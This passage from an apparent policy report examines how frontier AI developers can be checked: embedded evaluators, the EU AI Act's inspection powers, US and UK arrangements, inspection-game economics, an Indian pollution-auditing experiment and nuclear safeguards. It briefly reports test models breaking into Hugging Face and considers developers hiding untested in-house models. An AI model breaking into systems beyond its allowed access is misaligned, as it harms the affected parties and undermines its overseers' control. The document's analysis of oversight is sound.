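The open letter that cited the company heads was the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, work for organisations that have since become embedded evaluators, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want for their own work. Its five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

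Under the letter, independent evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. An AI company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. METR appears to meet the financial conditions, because it takes no cash and nobody has shown that its free tokens depend on its results. Accenture would fail if it did other significant business with Anthropic, and the same question applies to any large consulting firm. Goodfire's independence is also in doubt. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion but Goodfire rejected the idea.

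Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, would apply a much stricter test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties, and that free tokens are worth millions of dollars even if METR never sells them. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

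METR's published work is the best evidence against the concern that evaluators will try to please their friends at AI companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and judged that Anthropic's own report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

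The November findings are less clear evidence of independence. They were awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its progress has doubled in speed. Neither report rules out a subtler influence, such as a shared view of which questions are worth asking. More evaluators from different backgrounds would address that better than stricter rules about METR's friendships.

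The letter therefore also calls for several evaluation organisations with different expertise at each company, all free to explain where they disagree. Both companies have made a reasonable start. The subjects that Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study at OpenAI overlap enough that one organisation could notice something another had missed. Anthropic could go further by letting a second organisation study the evidence it redacted from METR's report. This would reveal nothing to competitors and would show readers whether another group of experts interpreted the evidence the same way.

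On transparency, the letter accepts redactions that protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions probably meets this standard, although its right to remove any non-public information went further. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models doesn't meet it, because the ban applies whether or not publication would harm anyone. The evaluators have been open about such limits. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. The letter lists work by METR and SecureBio among the early uses of AEF-1.

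The access condition is the most demanding because evaluators are supposed to see whatever a company's own senior risk assessors can see, and to speak to staff candidly and in private. OpenAI's pilot clearly fails this condition. Anthropic's October arrangement, as announced, comes closer to meeting it, but METR's first reports under the arrangement will be better evidence than the announcement.

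Evaluators' small numbers also limit what access can achieve. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR showed that two or three people can answer a single question about how fast a company is improving its models. A team that small can't watch a whole company, and even six evaluators with an employee's access could easily miss a project kept secret from most employees.

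The companies have published less about protection from retaliation than about any other condition. This protection is meant to keep evaluators from being sued or losing funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. Donations give METR some protection, because Anthropic can't cut off its income. Anthropic also gave METR more access after the critical review in May. But the terms that Transluce lists don't mention lawsuits or what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early.

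Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out. An evaluator that lost its access could tell the public what had happened, which might embarrass the company but wouldn't oblige it to let anyone back in.

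## Inspection backed by law

A law could give an inspector the right to stay that METR lacks at Anthropic, although many rules that mention audits would not. An inspection is imposed on a company, as opposed to invited by it, if it meets four conditions:

1. The inspector has a legal right to enter the company or to reach its systems and records.
2. The company has a duty to answer the inspector's questions.
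3. A company that refuses faces a penalty.
4. The company can't dismiss the inspector.

These conditions depend on one another. A company can ignore a duty to answer if silence has no consequences, and an inspector the company can replace has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

### What the European Commission can demand

Of the AI laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting all four. Four of its articles cover *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model itself. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Article 101 sets the fines. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever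 is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model only after consulting a board of member states. The office must also either lack the information to judge whether the company complies or be investigating a systemic risk. Each request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.

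The Act itself mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. As written, the rules allow more access than OpenAI has given any of its embedded evaluators.

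The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This is meant to stop a company from tracking regulators' searches, as Meta did with its Ad Library. But the company itself would switch off the logging, so the evaluators would have to trust it or check its systems themselves.

The fourth condition is met. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and a company may object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment. The first condition is met less fully than it appears, because Article 92 provides access to a model but does not mention searching offices or interviewing staff. An evaluator embedded at the company may learn things from informal conversations with engineers that the Commission would not think to ask about.

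These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. So far, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest, the power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, and how developers monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

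In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their models' break-ins. The AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There was no public sign yet of a fine or of an evaluation under Article 92.

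Bot Mutiny also notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. If the Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested, it may not cover the stronger in-house model in the running example either.

If it does, the Commission can ask the developer in writing whether it runs a stronger, untested model, which addresses the completeness claim in a way that no hash or signature can. The developer could lie, but Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers, and employees who knew the truth could report it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. None of this proves that there is no hidden model, but it makes one riskier to keep, because everyone who works on it would have to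 stay silent.

### Voluntary access in Britain and America

Britain's AISI has no statutory powers and meets none of the four conditions. It can test any model on sale, ask companies for earlier or deeper access, and publish what it finds. The developer decides whether AISI sees a model before release, as Anthropic's refusal in September 2026 showed.

American agencies are formally in much the same position. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June order that encourages companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The order also forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements, which rules out the third condition. The White House Accord is voluntary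 too.

Companies may feel less free than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill requiring pre-release approval as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Informal approval like this may keep some dangerous models off the market, but a company has no written rules to rely on if officials treat it unfairly, and the public can't tell what the officials checked.

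The federal government does have one compulsory tool, the subpoena, though Congress didn't design it for AI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company that defies such a demand risks a court order and then punishment for contempt, and it can't ask for a different investigator. However, a subpoena doesn't let the FTC test a model, and the FTC usually issues one after something has gone wrong. Subpoenas are best suited to checking public statements. If the developer's announcement misled customers, the FTC could demand the records behind it.

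Several states have begun to build a system of regular audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by an advocacy group that advised on some of the laws, describes measures that three states enacted in 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results.
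- California will develop standards for auditors and keep a public register of them. Nobody outside the register may sell an AI audit.
- Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to be audited, which goes beyond the self-reporting required by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Connecticut has also authorised a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

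### Licensed auditors or government evaluators

Congress has not gone as far as Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Several proposals rely on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to inspect AI companies. Fathom, which has promoted the idea for two years, explains that the government would set the safety standards and competing IVOs would test whether systems meet them.

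*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), shows in detail how legally required inspection could work. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year and have an audit every six months after that. The IVO would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. Its lead auditor would also have to certify that the report left out nothing material. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a new violation.

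The June draft would meet the first three conditions well and the fourth only in part. A federal centre would decide who gets a licence, but the developer would choose among the licensed IVOs and could probably switch to another. This is a milder form of the problem Fathom criticises in OpenAI's proposal, which lets developers hire their auditors. The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because the first year would be a grace period, a developer might face only four or five regular audits before the rules expired.

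In return, the draft would have overridden some state laws on AI developers for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December the politics had changed, and none of the three newer proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

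The revised FRONTIER Act provides for IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs and would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before internal use. Of the three, it is best suited to the developer's hidden in-house model, because the evaluators would already be on site and the company would break the law by using the model before they tested it.

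The table compares the main arrangements, including the June draft because its terms are the most complete.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Right of access | Duty to answer | Penalty for refusal | Can the company dismiss the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models, weights, code and hosting | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| FTC subpoena | In force | Documents and testimony | Yes | Court order, then contempt | No |
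| US executive order | In force, voluntary | None | No | None | Yes, by not taking part |
| UK AISI | No statutory powers | None | No | None | Yes, by refusing access |
| June draft in Congress | Not law | Records, staff and systems | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Partly, by hiring another licensed IVO |

### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but the comparison fits the SAFE AI Act better than it fits METR. In the United States, government examiners work all year inside the largest banks. They can see the accounts and question the staff, and a bank that refused could lose its licence. Bank supervision therefore meets all four conditions, and its record shows what can still go wrong.

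Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, published a critical review of its own work that April. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They then planned to lower its rating, but the bank failed before they did.

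According to the review, supervisors had been under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a good test of how supervisors respond to problems they find, though not a clean test of resident examiners, because it was not one of the giant banks that get the most intensive supervision. The examiners knew about many of the bank's problems and had the power to act on them, but they acted too slowly.

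AI inspectors would probably find it even harder to act quickly. Bank examiners work with measures that have agreed definitions, such as capital and cash reserves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration is one example. A regulator who wanted more evidence before acting could therefore keep finding reasons to wait.

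Deadlines and interim powers make it harder for a finding to go unaddressed for a year, although neither forces officials to use their powers. Under the June draft, an IVO that learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the regulator. The developer would have another seven days to respond, and the IVO would have to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. The EU's rules let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

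Bank supervision is also mostly secret. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank couldn't have known about the 31 findings, because examiners' reports and ratings are confidential. The EU's rules similarly protect business secrets, and the June draft would exempt audit reports from freedom of information requests. With inspection backed by law, the public would therefore often have to trust an agency instead of a company.

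### Objections to inspectors with powers

Governments may not have enough people qualified to carry out inspections. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, about as many as METR. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but reading it strictly could exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators, and reading it loosely would defeat its purpose. The shortage is a stronger argument against inspecting every company that uses AI than against inspecting the few that build the most advanced models.

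Inspectors could also leak secrets, or spies could steal secrets from them. The EU requires its experts to keep information confidential and maintain security procedures. Inspectors could also work on the company's own machines, as embedded evaluators do. The Commission can have logging switched off, though only as far as an evaluation needs it, but the same logs would help a company discover that somebody had copied its weights. A sensible compromise would be to keep logging on and have a third party hold the logs sealed unless there was evidence of a theft.

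Capture is harder to prevent by rule. Examiners who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Gyges's complaints about METR's friendships would apply equally to a government team drawn from the same small field. The June draft would require IVOs to disclose their funding, and would revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence or had verified models that turned out not to be safe enough. Revoking licences over unsafe models is a better safeguard than a declaration of interests, but it takes effect only after the IVO has made a serious mistake.

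The most serious objection to pre-release approval is that a government could misuse the power to block a model, for example to punish a company whose owner had criticised it or to help a rival. This objection applies more to officials who can block a release than to inspectors who can only examine the model. As Fathom describes the proposals, the June draft would require attorneys general to persuade a court to stop a company, while Anthropic has argued that the government itself should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too risky. Courts are slower, but they make officials give reasons in public. The EU gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it, although it can impose interim measures sooner.

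Finally, a law can go out of date faster than Congress can amend it. The June draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently enough to stay below it. The draft tries to avoid becoming outdated by letting IVOs propose their own methods and revoking their licences if those methods become obsolete. This makes sense, but it depends on the regulator noticing that a method no longer works.

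Delay is a related problem. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. During that time, the government might be able to stop a dangerous model but have no inspectors inside the company to warn it of the danger.

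## Penalties, inspection rates and who pays the auditor

A right to inspect changes a company's behaviour only if the company loses more than it gains by breaking the rules. That depends on how often inspectors come, how much they find, and how large the penalty is. Inspectors might not be necessary if companies with good safety records chose to prove it, and one argument in economics is that they would.

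### Why silence should look bad

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each can prove its score for free, and customers pay more for safety. If all five stay silent, customers assume each has the average score, 30, so the developer with 50 publishes its score. The other four now average 25, so the developer with 40 publishes too. The developers with 30 and then 20 publish for the same reason, and customers can work out that the last silent developer has the lowest score. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it reveals the information without a law or an inspector.

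Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the audience can tell when someone is withholding information. Neither condition is generally true of AI safety claims.

Suppose that proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 12 points. The developers with 50 and 40 still publish, but the one with 30 would be left with 18, which is less than the 20 that customers assume for the three that stay silent. Unravelling stops there, and customers can't tell a 30 from a 10. Proving a score can also harm the public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that publishing the exact prompts used in a safety test can make misuse easier. Publishing them also makes it harder to show that later models did not train on the test.

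Customers may notice a missing score for a model they use, but not for an in-house model they have never heard of. Even an outside assessment could go unnoticed, because one option GovAI considers for embedded assessments is to disclose nothing, not even that the assessment took place. A developer with a terrible result would then look the same as one that nobody had assessed. Because silence might also mean that the developer never ran the test, it is weaker evidence of a bad result, and a developer that fears such a result has a reason not to test.

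Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses non-disclosure when the audience's preferences are uncertain. For example, a model's high score for hacking may impress investors but alarm regulators, so a missing score is hard to interpret. Safety evidence can also put customers off, as OpenAI feared its text watermark would.

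People are also too trusting when information is withheld. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the people they were trying to influence were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers get very little feedback on whether a developer has underestimated the risk of a rare catastrophe.

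*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%, but no developer committed to letting outsiders report independently and without suppression. If unravelling worked well here, the developer with the least to hide should have made that commitment early. Unravelling is more plausible for the claim that a provider is serving the model customers paid for, because customers care about this and can easily see which providers offer no proof.

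### How often an inspector must come

Game theorists study the alternative as an *inspection game*. Suppose a developer gains G from an undetected breach, such as using a model before the required tests, and loses F if the inspector catches it. The inspector comes with probability p in any given period and, having come, detects a breach with probability d. The developer's expected gain from a breach is

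(1 − pd)G − pdF.

This is negative, so the developer complies, when

p > G / (d(G + F)).

If G is 100, F is 900 and d is 0.5, then p must exceed 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2. The inspector has to visit in more than one period out of five.

If d were only 0.1, p would have to exceed 1, so even an inspector who came every time couldn't deter the breach. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that limited access makes outside evaluators miss more problems, which would lower d. A law that provides for frequent audits but shallow access could therefore fail to deter breaches.

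The fine can also be too small. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 2 / (2 + 1.2), or about 63%. If d is 0.5, no inspection rate would be enough. In practice F is larger than the fine, because the Commission can also take the model off the market and customers may leave.

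*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in them. One audit has a 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. The paper recommends better detection and better-targeted checks over more auditors, since automated checks cost almost nothing extra. But in this example, perfect detection would raise the chance per audit only to 40%, while checking 16 controls would raise it to 64%. The advice fits AI models better, because current tests for a model's hidden abilities may detect far fewer than 80% of them.

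### Why a higher fine may not reduce breaches

So far the inspector has had no interests of its own. A real agency has a budget and other work to do. Suppose that each inspection costs it c and that detecting a breach is worth V. If developers commit breaches at rate q, an average inspection is worth dqV, so the agency inspects only if q is above

c / (dV).

With c = 5, V = 100 and d = 0.5, this is 10%. If breaches were rarer, the agency would send its staff elsewhere, and developers would break the rules more often. If breaches were more common, the agency would inspect more, and developers would become more careful. In equilibrium, developers breach the rules 10% of the time and the agency inspects 20% of the time.

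Suppose the legislature raises the penalty from 900 to 1,900. The equilibrium inspection rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but the breach rate stays at 10% because it depends only on c, d and V. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, likewise concluded that higher penalties reduce policing but not crime, and argued that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. For AI, that would mean making inspections cheaper or more effective, or rewarding the agency more for what it finds. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the size of the temptation doesn't affect the equilibrium breach rate either.

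The result seems odd because people tend to treat the chance of an inspection as fixed, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on how many people carry umbrellas. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Police, for example, respond to how many people speed.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to an AI system and its auditor, cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts. But offenders also responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts, so heavier fines probably have some effect on offending.

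The agency's reward may also depend on the fine. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects to Tsebelis's argument on the grounds that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from their models, the regulator counts the fines as revenue. If the agency's reward V equals the fine F, doubling the fine halves the breach rate. But an agency funded by fines earns nothing when everyone complies, so it has a reason to report breaches that didn't happen.

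### Announcing the rate in advance

An agency can avoid this problem by committing to an inspection rate before developers decide whether to comply. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. In the example, the agency announces that it will inspect 21% of the time, whatever it finds. This is above the 20% threshold, so developers comply. A higher fine is now useful, because with a penalty of 1,900 the agency could announce 11% and get the same compliance at about half the cost.

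A promise to inspect is hard to keep because once developers comply, inspectors find nothing, and an agency's budget is easy to cut when it has found nothing for three years. A statute can help by fixing the schedule, as the June draft in Congress would by requiring audits every six months. But *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that commitment isn't always in the enforcer's interest, because its value depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

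A fixed number of visits creates another difficulty, because the company can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analysed an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the company obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, it is free to break them. An agency could avoid this by making a separate random draw each month. A 21% chance of a visit each month comes to about two and a half visits a year on average, and the company could learn nothing about April from a visit in March. The agency would need a budget that could cover more visits than average in some years.

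In von Stengel's model, the inspector can detect only a breach that happens during the visit. A tamper-evident log would relax this assumption, because an inspector who arrived in June could check what the company had recorded in April. Built-in evidence can therefore let an inspection detect earlier breaches, provided the company logged them.

### The Gujarat experiment

All of this assumes that inspectors report what they find. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

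Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

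- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

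Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

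The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of this reduction. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

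However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the inspection game may explain. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% above the limit, so these plants had little to fear from an honest report.

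Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system started getting it at the same time.

The old system had failed despite sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and could strike them off for false reports. American proposals for licensed AI auditors rely on similar tools. Gujarat's experience suggests that a licence offers weak protection when the client chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements.

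### From hundreds of plants to a few developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can assess frontier AI models. They have few possible clients, so random assignment would keep bringing the same people together. It would also waste effort, since an evaluator can take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A three-year assignment would still prevent a developer from replacing an auditor it didn't like.

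A small market also makes each client more valuable. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one of them leaves. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they say American experience shows this isn't enough. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

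Back-checks are easier to transfer to AI. A second evaluator could re-run a random tenth of the tests, using a hash of the weights to confirm that it had the same model. But two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar results, while two AI evaluators may disagree for good reasons, just as METR's different methods gave different results for Anthropic's acceleration. Paying for accuracy would then reward the first evaluator for guessing what the second would say. Such payments would work better for tests with a fixed procedure and a clear score.

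### Who could pay

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Axios reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the big AI companies. The alternatives leave conflicts of their own:

| Who pays | Example | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being audited | Licensed auditors in the June draft | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again |
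| Donors | METR | Donors may have investments or strong views, and can stop giving |
| Rival developers | Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese companies review each other's models | A reviewer gains from a rival's bad result and from its secrets |
| Taxpayers | Britain's AISI | The government may want its own companies to win, or may cut the budget |
| All developers, through a levy | Gujarat's central fund is the nearest precedent | The auditor wants to please whoever assigns the work, and a few large payers can lobby that body |
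| Insurers | An insurer that audits a developer before covering it | The insurer has little reason to care about damage beyond the policy's limit |

No method of payment removes personal ties. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended.

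Smaller reforms can help even if developers keep paying their auditors. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. A company then can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, although it can still hire a different agency next time.

A levy combined with outside assignment would deal with that as well, but it would be unusual. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. Somebody would also have to run the system. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits lack credibility and proposes a standing board to develop and update audit rules. Such a board could also assign the auditors and order back-checks, but those powers would make it a more attractive target for lobbying. Manheim and colleagues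 already warn of regulatory capture in the pharmaceutical industry, one of their models for AI.

Back-checks could begin without waiting for a levy. Developers could go on paying their main auditors while a public body chose and paid a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. The main auditor would still want to keep its client, but it would know that an evaluator with no stake in the contract might check its work.

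## What weapons treaties show about inspectors

Gujarat's auditors knew where every chimney was. Weapons inspectors have a harder job, because a state that breaks a treaty will usually do so at a site it hasn't declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews more than 50 years of nuclear verification under more than a dozen agreements, a far longer record than AI inspectors have.

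### Accounting for uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They may still run nuclear power stations, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, checks that they don't turn their nuclear material into bombs. Each state declares the facilities that hold this material and reports how much enters, leaves and stays. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals behind. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the state could make a weapon from the material, and they make some visits at random times.

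Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the state has taken a little material from 10 of them. If inspectors choose 20 containers at random and measure them precisely, the chance that they miss all 10 is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) ≈ 10%.

The inspectors therefore have about a 90% chance of noticing, roughly the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material. If the state had emptied a single container instead, the same sample would have only a 20% chance of including it. Inspectors guard against this by taking quick, rough measurements of many more containers.

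Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards, which is good evidence that the accounting works. But seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty, and the most advanced programmes relied mainly on facilities they had kept secret.

### How the IAEA came to check completeness

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the outside world learned that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon. Its secret programme used buildings next to facilities it had declared. The inspectors' agreement with Iraq focused on known facilities and gave them little power to look elsewhere. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators of such agreements expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, and doubted that most states could build a whole nuclear industry by themselves. The negotiators also thought governments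 wouldn't accept inspectors who could search widely.

North Korea submitted its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992, and inspections began. Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes a mismatch between the plutonium and nuclear waste that North Korea had declared and the IAEA's own analysis, which suggested that there was more plutonium. Making plutonium leaves waste that can contradict a false declaration, whereas an action missing from an AI developer's log leaves no such evidence. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused. The inspectors had detected the problem but couldn't force their way in, and years of diplomacy failed to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

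The IAEA responded to these cases by reinterpreting its powers and seeking new ones. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed its duty to check for undeclared as well as declared material. Inspectors could start some of the new work at once, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. For the rest, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the *Additional Protocol*, in May 1997, which each state must accept separately.

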